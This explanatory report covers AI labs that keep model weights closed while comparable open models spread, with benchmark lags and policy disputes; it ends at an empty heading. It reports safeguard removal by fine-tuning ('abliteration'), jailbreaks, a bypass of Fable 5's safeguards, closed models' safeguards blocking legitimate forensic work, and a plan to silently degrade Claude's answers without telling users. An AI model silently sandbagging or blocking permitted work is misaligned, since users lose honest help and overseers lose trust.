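# AI developers that kept model weights closed while comparable open models circulated

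## Withholding weights and what a release cascade is

A company that has trained an AI model can publish it for anyone to download, sell access to it over the internet, or keep it in the laboratory. Over the past few years, several companies have withheld models while other developers published ones with roughly the same capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI continued to withhold their best language models after Meta published a large one, Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024. Microsoft withheld VALL-E and OpenAI withheld Voice Engine, both of which imitate a person's voice from a short recording, while other groups put voice-cloning models online. These decisions run contrary to a common argument that once one developer has published a capability, the others lose much of their reason for withholding it.

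### What weights are and what publishing them allows

A model's weights are a file of numbers. A July 2024 report on open models by NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, describes them as the parameters that determine what output a model produces from an input, such as a typed question. Training adjusts the weights over a great many examples, and nobody writes them by hand. A current model has billions of them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

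Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it without its developer. For this reason, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) defines a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. Such a model is usually called an open-weight model. A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer.

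Publishing a model's weights lets people run it privately on their own computers. In October 2026 Meta released an open-weight version of its Muse Spark model with 816 billion parameters, and NDTV's *Meta Releases Open-Weight Muse Spark Model For Coding, Agentic Tasks* reports that it runs on two Apple desktop computers. A hospital or bank can use such a model on confidential records without sending them to anyone. The developer cannot see whether people are using the model to summarise case notes or write malicious software.

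Users can also change an open-weight model. The main technique is fine-tuning, or further training on new data, such as text in a language the original training data neglected. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected that gap to widen. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards a developer trained into a model, so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and users can then share the altered copy. Uncensoring a model is now called "abliteration", and CBS News found more than 8,000 models under that search term on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

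The developer also cannot take the weights back. It can remove them from Hugging Face, but people keep the copies they have already downloaded. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. NTIA thought takedown requests might have some effect for very large models, since these tend to need commercial data centres, which a government or a rights holder can approach. Muse Spark can run on two desktop machines, which suggests that size offers less protection than it did in 2024. People who otherwise disagree about open models agree that released weights cannot be recalled. Kapoor and colleagues call the release of weights irreversible, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same point in a July 2026 statement, adding that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult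 to apply to such models.

### What a developer keeps by running a service

A closed model may still have millions of users. They reach it through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model and get answers. Every request passes through computers that the developer or a partner controls. The researcher Toby Shevlane called this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises his idea as a controlled interface that lets the developer enforce its rules of use, monitor what users do, and revoke their access.

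In 2026, Anthropic found that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, the company banned and reported accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model would probably not have known about such use.

A service also lets the developer decide which requests the model will answer and change that decision later. OpenAI launched its GPT-6.2 models on 17 November 2026 with tighter safeguards around riskier cybersecurity requests. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work and GPT-6.2 Sol*, reports that these safeguards also restrict some legitimate research into software vulnerabilities. Hugging Face had a similar problem earlier in 2026, when its staff tried to reverse-engineer a break-in to the company's servers by OpenAI's AI agents.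 The safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

Keeping weights private also lets a developer charge for use of a model and treat customers differently. Anthropic's two newest models in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, share one underlying architecture and differ in their safety restrictions. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* gives the price as $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model returns. Anyone can pay to use Fable. Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, is open only to organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences that Anthropic has approved. This restricted access depends on the weights staying private, because a company that had published them could not keep the two groups of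 customers apart.

This control is incomplete. Users of closed models find "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving answers it should withhold, and NTIA noted that some users can also remove safeguards by fine-tuning the model through the API. The developer can still respond to such a trick for all users at once.

### Weights, use and method

Writers often place release decisions on a scale from closed to open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. The scale is useful, but a developer makes several decisions at once and may be more open in some than in others. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) notes that even among downloadable models, risks and benefits depend on which components the developer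 has made public.

A developer can separately withhold a model's weights, use of the model, and the description of its design and training that would help another group build its own. It can withhold use by offering no service or by admitting only some customers.

Microsoft published the method behind VALL-E and withheld the rest. It said that it had trained the system on 60,000 hours of English speech and that the system could imitate a stranger's voice from a three-second sample. It also put up a page of samples "for research demonstration purposes only". When a member of the public asked on Microsoft's help forum which subscription to buy (Barton, 2023, *How do we gain access to VALL-E?*), a Microsoft moderator replied that there was no public access in any form and no waiting list.

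OpenAI, by contrast, keeps the weights of its frontier models (those among the most capable general models of their time). It offers them to customers through ChatGPT Work, the programming tool Codex and the API, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic likewise sells the use of Claude and keeps the weights. OpenAI also kept the weights of Voice Engine while letting selected customers use the model, and in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) it explained the technique to the public "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not".

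The three decisions affect one another. A published method helps outsiders start building an open equivalent, an open-weight model that can do roughly what the withheld model does. A company that publishes its method but withholds its weights may therefore help create a competitor that later makes its restraint look pointless.

### Why one release might set off others

A release cascade occurs when one developer's publication of model weights leads others to publish comparable models they had been withholding. Two companies that publish in the same month for unrelated commercial reasons do not make a cascade, because neither release caused the other.

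A release cascade could begin when one developer withholds a model to prevent misuse and a rival publishes the weights of an equally able one. Withholding protects the public only against people who cannot get the same capability elsewhere, and would-be misusers can now download the rival's model. The first developer's restraint therefore prevents less harm, perhaps none. If that developer already had a reason to publish, such as winning users or helping researchers, that reason may now prevail. Its release then leaves the next developer with even less harm to prevent by withholding.

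Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts the central step into a formula. While a model stays restricted, each kind of actor has some chance per year of obtaining an adequate substitute. The routes include independent development, theft, leaks, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), access bought through intermediaries, and releases by competitors. Add the rates of all these routes together and call the total λ. If the rate is constant, the probability that the actor has a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Let q stand for how much the model would add to the actor's capability. Publishing the model then adds, at that date, an expected

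q × e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, well-resourced adversaries have a λ of 0.95 per year, which means an average wait of a little over a year. Publication would add about 39 per cent of q for them after one year and 15 per cent after two. Opportunists, who don't make the same effort, have a λ near zero, so publication would add almost all of q for them at either date. These rates are assumptions that nobody has measured.

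When a rival publishes an open equivalent, anyone able to run it immediately has a substitute, so the probability of having a substitute becomes 1 and a second release adds nothing further. This is true for opportunists as well as state agencies, so a rival's release should influence a developer that is withholding weights more than the slow spread of a capability through theft or imitation does.

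The argument depends heavily on what counts as "adequate", which Commey defines task by task. One model may replace another for finding flaws in software and still fall short at carrying out an intrusion. The formula also treats substitutes as all or nothing, but a real open model may do most of what the withheld one does, and the part it can't do may be the dangerous part. The argument also tends to leave out the effect on benefits. If an open equivalent already serves the people who would misuse a second model, it also serves many of the people who would use that model well, so the public gains less from the second release too.

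Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. NTIA adopted it as the right measure for policy on open weights and said that regulators should compare a future model with the weights already in circulation. However, it did not accept the reasoning behind a release cascade, and wrote that the presence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

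The argument also assumes that developers kept their weights private because they feared harm. Commey defines a private laboratory's objective as its profit under a given release policy minus whatever share of the resulting harm it takes into account. An open equivalent reduces the harm that a further release would add, but it may have little effect on the profit a company expects from selling access. A company that withheld its weights mainly for that profit has no obvious reason to join a cascade.

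### When restraint counts as having held

Restraint "held" if the developer still had not published the weights of the withheld model, or of a comparable successor, after an open equivalent existed. The definition requires an open equivalent because without one the developer has no cascade to resist. It includes successors because companies replace their models every few months, and a company that published this year's flagship would have little basis for claiming restraint because it kept last year's closed.

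Opening a service to the public does not count as publishing weights, but it changes what the public can do, so the account of each case includes it. The same goes for lending weights to vetted researchers, since the developer still chooses who has them. Publishing a smaller or weaker model does not change the verdict, provided that the model really is weaker. That condition needs careful checking for OpenAI, which has published the gpt-oss open-weight language models, and for Microsoft, which released and then withdrew a different speech model, VibeVoice.

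The test is based only on conduct, so a company passes whether it acted out of caution, for money, or out of indifference to an old research project. Passing does not prove that anyone was safer as a result.

| What the developer withheld | Since | Open equivalent | Position in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of Anthropic's Claude models | The first Claude, 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024), then later open-weight models such as Kimi K3 | Weights private. Fable 5.2 on general sale, Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations, as Mint reports |
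| Weights of OpenAI's frontier language models | GPT-3, 2020 | The same | Weights private. OpenAI sells the use of GPT-6.2 Astra; smaller gpt-oss models are open-weight |
| Weights and use of Microsoft's VALL-E | 2023 | Open-weight voice-cloning models that need only a short recording | Weights private and no service |
| Weights of OpenAI's Voice Engine, and use of it by the general public | March 2024 | The same kind of voice-cloning model | Weights private. OpenAI offers voice cloning to eligible customers |

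Each open equivalent listed here is a candidate, and how closely it matches the withheld model has to be judged from the evidence. According to CBS News, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, says the model trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI but claims it beats some closed frontier models at particular tasks.

Masnick's hostile commentary *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) said at the end of July that Anthropic had so far refused to release any open-weight model. Microsoft's position has also changed little. On its *VALL-E Family* page, still online that month, Microsoft presents the improved VALL-E 2 and says it has no plans to build the model into a product or widen public access.

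Voice Engine is harder to track because it may no longer exist as a separate model. The Decoder, a technology news site, judged that the broader abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o had apparently replaced it. By October 2026, OpenAI was letting eligible business customers create a voice from a recording if the speaker also recorded a set sentence of consent. OpenAI's instructions to developers do not mention Voice Engine, so the table lists this service as a successor in function, whichever model it uses.

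## How close open language models came to the closed frontier

Open-weight models matched the best closed language models, at least on text, for a few weeks in the summer of 2024. Closed developers have led for most of the time since, usually by three to seven months, depending on the task and how researchers measure the lead.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of text. Training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, almost 50 times as many as for the largest Llama 2 model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 2.7 × 10²⁵. Meta's published model therefore probably took at least as much computation to train as one a rival was selling.

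The Llama 3.1 licence required users to follow an acceptable use policy and to include an attribution notice if they passed the model on. A company with more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that Meta dropped a clause from the licence for Llama 3, which was released three months earlier. The clause had barred users from using the model's output to improve other large language models, so its removal allowed other developers to use the 405B model for distillation.

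Meta compared the model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the flagships of OpenAI and Anthropic. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | What it covers | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 73.3 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
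| MATH | Competition mathematics | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

Llama scored below GPT-4o on all five tests, but always by less than three points. It beat Claude on two of them. Each HumanEval score has a margin of error of more than four points, which is too wide to rank the three models on that test. The only large gap was on GPQA, where Llama scored eight points below Claude.

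Meta also asked people to compare the models' answers to about 7,000 prompts that its modelling teams had not seen in advance. Annotators rated the 405B model about level with GPT-4o on English prompts and above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they preferred Claude for coding and reasoning. Meta admitted that tone, structure and length had heavily influenced these ratings. All of this evidence comes from Meta's tests of its own product and covers only text. Meta was still working on versions of Llama that could handle images and speech and did not release them with the 405B model.

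In outside measurements, Meta's 405B model matched the closed flagships on common tests but perhaps not on less familiar ones. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gave the 405B model 128, the original GPT-4o 128 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130, and treated the Meta and Anthropic models as level. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, the 405B model matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release, and that Anthropic had already moved well past GPT-4 by then.

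Meta also tested whether its 405B Llama model would help attackers. Sixty-two of its own staff, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted a simulated hacking challenge using only the internet, then a second of similar difficulty using the model as well. The model made no significant difference. A separate study, in which pairs of people planned fictitious biological or chemical attacks, also found no significant benefit. Meta had an interest in these results, but if they are right, the danger of publishing the weights of a comparable closed model in 2024 was already small, whether or not Llama existed.

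### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

OpenAI ended the tie on 12 September 2024, seven weeks after Meta's release, by introducing o1-preview and o1-mini. These were its first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI scored o1-mini, on the model's most thorough setting, at 137, nine points above the 405B model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an open-weight reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computation that Meta used for its 405B model. A newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. On WeirdML, R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model, but it arrived four months after o1-preview and did not fully catch up. DeepSeek's May 2025 update came within a point of o1 on the ECI, but OpenAI had released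 the stronger o3 by then.

A model can score well and still take few customers from its rivals. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely too sweeping, but they usefully compare R1 with two open-weight models from summer 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the latter made by the Chinese company Z.ai. In their view, both can do many of the coding and agentic tasks (those in which a model takes a series of actions by itself) that have brought Anthropic most of its growth. If so, these models threaten Anthropic's revenue in a way that R1 did not.

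Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by the maker of the Firefox browser, compares it with closed models task by task:

- **Building websites:** K3 went straight to the top of a public ranking based on developers' blind votes.
- **Working in a computer's command line:** K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.
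- **Resolving real software problems:** K3 scored 81.2 on FrontierSWE, against 86.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.
- **Professional knowledge work:** Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. By the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable's work about 63 per cent of the time.

The developers themselves ran most of these tests, so they deserve the same caution as Meta's figures for Llama.

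K3 did much worse at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested it on 41 flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web programs. The Decoder reports that K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, although it set a new high for open-weight models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

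K3 may therefore replace a closed model for building a website but not for breaking into a browser. Cyberattacks are among the main harms that closed developers cite as reasons for caution.

### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually express the gap in months. They find an older closed model that performs about as well as the best open one and count the time between the two releases.

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared the best closed and best open models over time, using their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measured how many months the open models lagged. It counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. By this rule DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. The average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1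 to 5.3 months. Epoch gave the average as three months in its headline.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it identified the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. Epoch described the result as a slight widening since its previous estimate, but that estimate used a different method, which could account for some or all of the difference. The lag becomes six months if an open model must score higher than the closed one to count as having caught up.

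Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months comes from a different kind of data. The research organisation METR records how long a skilled person would need for various tasks, then works out the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla found that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. A closed model with a lead of 4.4 months can therefore handle tasks longer by a factor of

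2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

When a closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, its open contemporary can manage tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla also found that the task length open models can manage doubled every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. However, Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and Epoch's figures do not show the gap closing that quickly.

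AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyberattacks and uses two kinds of test. One consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and allows a model five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The other is a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. From these results, AISI puts the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

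AISI gives more weight to the short tasks, because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls halfway through a network lacks hacking skill or loses track of what it is doing during a long task. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

A later estimate of the cyber lag is near the top of AISI's range. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, performed about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. In September 2026, Epoch had already found a similar lag outside security, of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

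These differences arise partly because some tests are easier to prepare for than others. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Public benchmarks may therefore understate the lag. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models from the public. Outsiders can't test these models, so the calculation omits them and makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

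An open model may also be only a few months behind and still be much weaker, if closed developers have just made a sudden advance. A programmer writing as yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure, matching a GPT model from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat them.

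A long lag behind closed models does not make an open model harmless. Epoch AI reported in late October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. CAISI judged that the earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

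### What a closed developer can still sell

If an open model matches a closed developer's flagship several months after the flagship's release, the developer may have lost little, because it has probably replaced that flagship already.

On 20 April 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI scored it at 151.6, slightly above the 149.9 of Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.5. These scores are uncertain by several points either way, but if the two models were equally useful, the open one came out almost five months after the closed one.

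| Model | Release | ECI score | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.9 | Closed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 | Closed |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | Closed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 156.2 | Closed |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Open |

Anthropic had released two better models by the time K2.6 appeared, the second only four days before. It was releasing a new Opus about every ten weeks. At that pace, a company can release one or two more models in the four months it takes an open model to match its last one. A customer who needed the best available results still had a reason to pay Anthropic or OpenAI.

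The open models that AISI tested were much cheaper than closed ones of similar ability, so customers who were content with Opus 4.5 had less reason to keep paying for it. One long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far. To keep those customers, Anthropic would have had to lower the price of Opus 4.5 or offer something besides the model.

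In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27 per cent named the cost of infrastructure as an obstacle to using open models, 23 per cent named the difficulty of deploying and running them, and only 17 per cent said the models were not good enough. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to a lack of good tools. A company that buys a closed service avoids much of the work of deploying and running a model, and often gets security certifications and privacy guarantees too.

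On 20 April 2026, an open equivalent existed for Opus 4.5 but not for Opus 4.7. The argument for a release cascade therefore applies much more to a company's old flagships than to its current one.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta departed from the policy it had followed with the 405B model. In April 2025 it published the weights of two Llama 4 models, but unlike the 405B model, neither was close to the frontier. The larger, Maverick, scored 134 on the ECI, compared with 139 for Anthropic's earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

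A year later Meta had a competitive model again, Muse Spark, which it released on 8 April 2026 as a service only, keeping the weights closed. Epoch AI scored it at 155, less than three points below the best closed model of the time and more than five above any open-weight one. Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer in August and an open-weight version of Muse Spark in October.

This sequence looks rather like a release cascade, though the order of events doesn't establish that rivals' releases changed Meta's mind. Meta held back Muse Spark when no open model matched it and published a version of it six months later, when one probably did. Mozilla put the best open model only five ECI points behind the best closed one on 1 September, which would make that open model at least about as capable as Muse Spark had been in April. But Meta had published the 405B model in 2024 without waiting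 for anyone else to release an equal, saying then that it hoped to encourage research and innovation.

More American companies have since published open models. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that in the same week Nvidia and the start-up Reflection released models that companies can run on their own servers. The accounting firm EY is adapting Nvidia's model to financial documents. Reflection launched with more than 40 partners, including Microsoft. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and MiniMax cut their prices in response.

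These releases matter partly because they give businesses that won't use Chinese models more alternatives to Anthropic and OpenAI, even if the new models are no closer to the frontier than Kimi K3. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

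## Anthropic's closed language models

Anthropic began selling access to Claude in 2023 and had not published the weights of any version by November 2026. In July 2024, Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic kept its own model closed. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also closed. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026. In September, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 per cent. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2, which was also closed and a fifth cheaper than Fable 5.1.

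Anthropic responded to competition from open models by releasing new models and lowering prices. Masnick complained that it had refused to release any open-weight model, a complaint that applied to small research models as well as Claude. Anthropic's main launches that autumn did not include an open-weight model.

### The letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 caused alarm in Washington because it came close to the best American models at a much lower price. The Trump administration considered sanctions and other action against Chinese open models. On Friday 24 July, 25 companies and groups replied with an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging the government not to crack down. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, lists Mistral, Palantir, IBM, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation among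 the other signatories. Nvidia organised the letter, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X.

The signatories argued that open weights create competition among chip makers, cloud companies and application developers as well as model developers. They also argued that customers who hold a model's weights control their own data and can't be locked into one supplier. Many of the signatories stood to gain from open weights. For example, Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Hugging Face distributes the weights.

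OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three leading sellers of closed models, did not sign at first. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the weekend, which left Anthropic as the only major holdout. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, pointed this out on X.

Signing the letter did not oblige anyone to publish a model. OpenAI signed and kept the weights of its frontier models, and Microsoft signed while withholding VALL-E. OpenAI, like Anthropic, had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The letter therefore separated Anthropic from OpenAI and Google in stated policy, but all three kept their best models closed.

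### Amodei's reply

In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". They cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them, and they benefit businesses, developers and researchers.

Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression at home. This danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. He thought the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry.

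Open weights matter more to Amodei's second fear, that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will behave dangerously. He thought open-weight models were potentially riskier than closed ones in this respect, because their developers lose control of them. But he argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning such attacks.

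He proposed three other measures:

- **Chips:** keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling.
- **Distillation:** deter companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale.
- **Testing:** require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He disputed their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Producing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went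 well, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

This is a claim about what future models might do, and Amodei wanted to settle it with tests. He also allowed that researchers might find ways to make open-weight models safer, and mentioned work on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio. His position therefore allows for publishing a capable model that passes the tests. He accepted that testing would have to be global and would need China's agreement.

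Amodei was writing about how governments should treat other companies' models, and he did not explain why Anthropic keeps its own weights private. His points about misuse apply readily to the strongest versions of Claude but much less to old ones. If a harmless open model is a public good, Anthropic could provide one by publishing a version of Claude that open models overtook long ago. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an obvious candidate, since Meta's tests found no significant benefit to attackers from the comparable Llama model. Someone would have to repeat those tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the danger Amodei described is a weak reason for keeping its weights private in 2026.

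### Control over models already on sale

Anthropic had to withdraw a model in 2026. In April it announced Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and offered it only to selected government agencies, banks and software companies. Two months later it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general market, with safeguards that blocked cybersecurity work, but someone soon found a way around them.

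The US government then ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that the government lifted the limits on Fable after Anthropic added classifiers, programs that detect and block prohibited requests. Mythos became available again later to a smaller group of users.

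None of this would have been possible if Anthropic had published the weights. A government can also use a developer's control over its service, and in June the US government cut off many customers who had done nothing wrong.

Anthropic objected to the order on marginal-risk grounds. It said that the method of bypassing Fable's safeguards had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other publicly available models could find them without any bypass. Constantin considers this the same argument that the signatories of the July letter made. The arguments are similar, but Anthropic was defending continued access to a service that it could still monitor and change. It accepted that comparable tools elsewhere made one failure of its safeguards less serious, but did not say that they made the safeguards pointless.

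Anthropic still relied on safeguards in November, when it said that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allowed it to offer Fable 5.2 to all users, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone with the weights could try to remove those safeguards.

Another of Anthropic's reasons for keeping its weights closed relates to the speed of AI development. In the technical document that accompanied Fable 5, the company said it worried about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards. It therefore limited Claude's usefulness for building frontier language models, including for tasks such as designing the software for large training runs. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* reports that Anthropic first planned to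 weaken its answers to such requests without telling the user. After objections, the company decided to pass the requests openly to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Publishing Claude's weights would defeat this policy, because a competitor could use the model for such work without limits and study how it was built. A comparable open model weakens this reason for keeping the weights closed less than it weakens the argument about misuse, because Kimi K3 may already give a hacker most of what he needs, but a rival laboratory would still learn something from a better model.

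### Protecting the weights from theft

Anthropic spends money to protect its model weights from theft, whereas an open release would make them public. In May 2025 it applied a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, its announcement, describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, these limits would make them slow to copy and give Anthropic a better chance of noticing a theft.

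Anthropic repeated the concern about theft in the prospectus for its stock market listing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned that foreign states and its own staff might attack its models and other intellectual property. A spy might take a job there under a false identity, or outsiders might pressure an employee into passing on secrets.

A company that thinks a foreign state would plant an employee to steal its model weights has little reason to publish them. But the weights become less valuable to steal as competitors catch up. A state that can download Kimi K3 gains little by stealing an equally capable Claude model, so the risk of theft gives Anthropic a much better reason to keep its newest weights closed than its oldest.

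### Distillation

Closed weights do not stop competitors from distilling a model through its ordinary service. Anthropic complained about such distillation in February 2026. In June it wrote to the US Senate's banking committee, accusing the Chinese company Alibaba of "the largest known distillation attack" against it.

In his July statement, Amodei explained that distillation concerns Anthropic because it needs much less computing power than training from scratch, and so lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow. He thought it could bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it. If he is right, Anthropic's paid service has helped produce the comparable open models that compete with it.

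The accusations about Kimi K3 are less certain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions amid claims that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Fable 5. Masnick reports that several people he spoke to could not see how Moonshot would have done this, because Fable had been on sale only briefly and was unavailable for part of that time. He also rejects the word "theft", arguing that distillation is a way of learning from published work. He thinks Anthropic is badly placed to object because it paid authors a large settlement over a library of pirated books.

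According to Axios, advocates of open models warn that treating distillation as intellectual property theft could restrict open-weight models in practice, even those built independently.

Developers who distill Claude by training their own models on its answers also pay Anthropic for those answers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that Anthropic's amended filing gave no further detail on how much revenue comes from distillers, although the company has been trying to limit the practice. Publishing the weights would end that revenue and make copying much easier, because a competitor could start from Claude itself instead of imitating it one answer at a time.

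### The money at stake

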